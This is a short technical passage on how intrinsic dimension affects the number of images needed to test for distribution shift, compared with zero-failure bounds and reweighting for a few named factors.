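Intrinsic dimension doesn't affect the zero-failure bound or the number of images needed to estimate the frequencies of a fixed list of conditions. It does limit tests for arbitrary changes in the profile, because the number of images they need grows exponentially with it. For reweighting, how many coordinates shift, and how far, matters more than how many there are. Intrinsic dimension is therefore an obstacle when the whole scene changes, but not when only a few factors change and the assessor can name and measure them.
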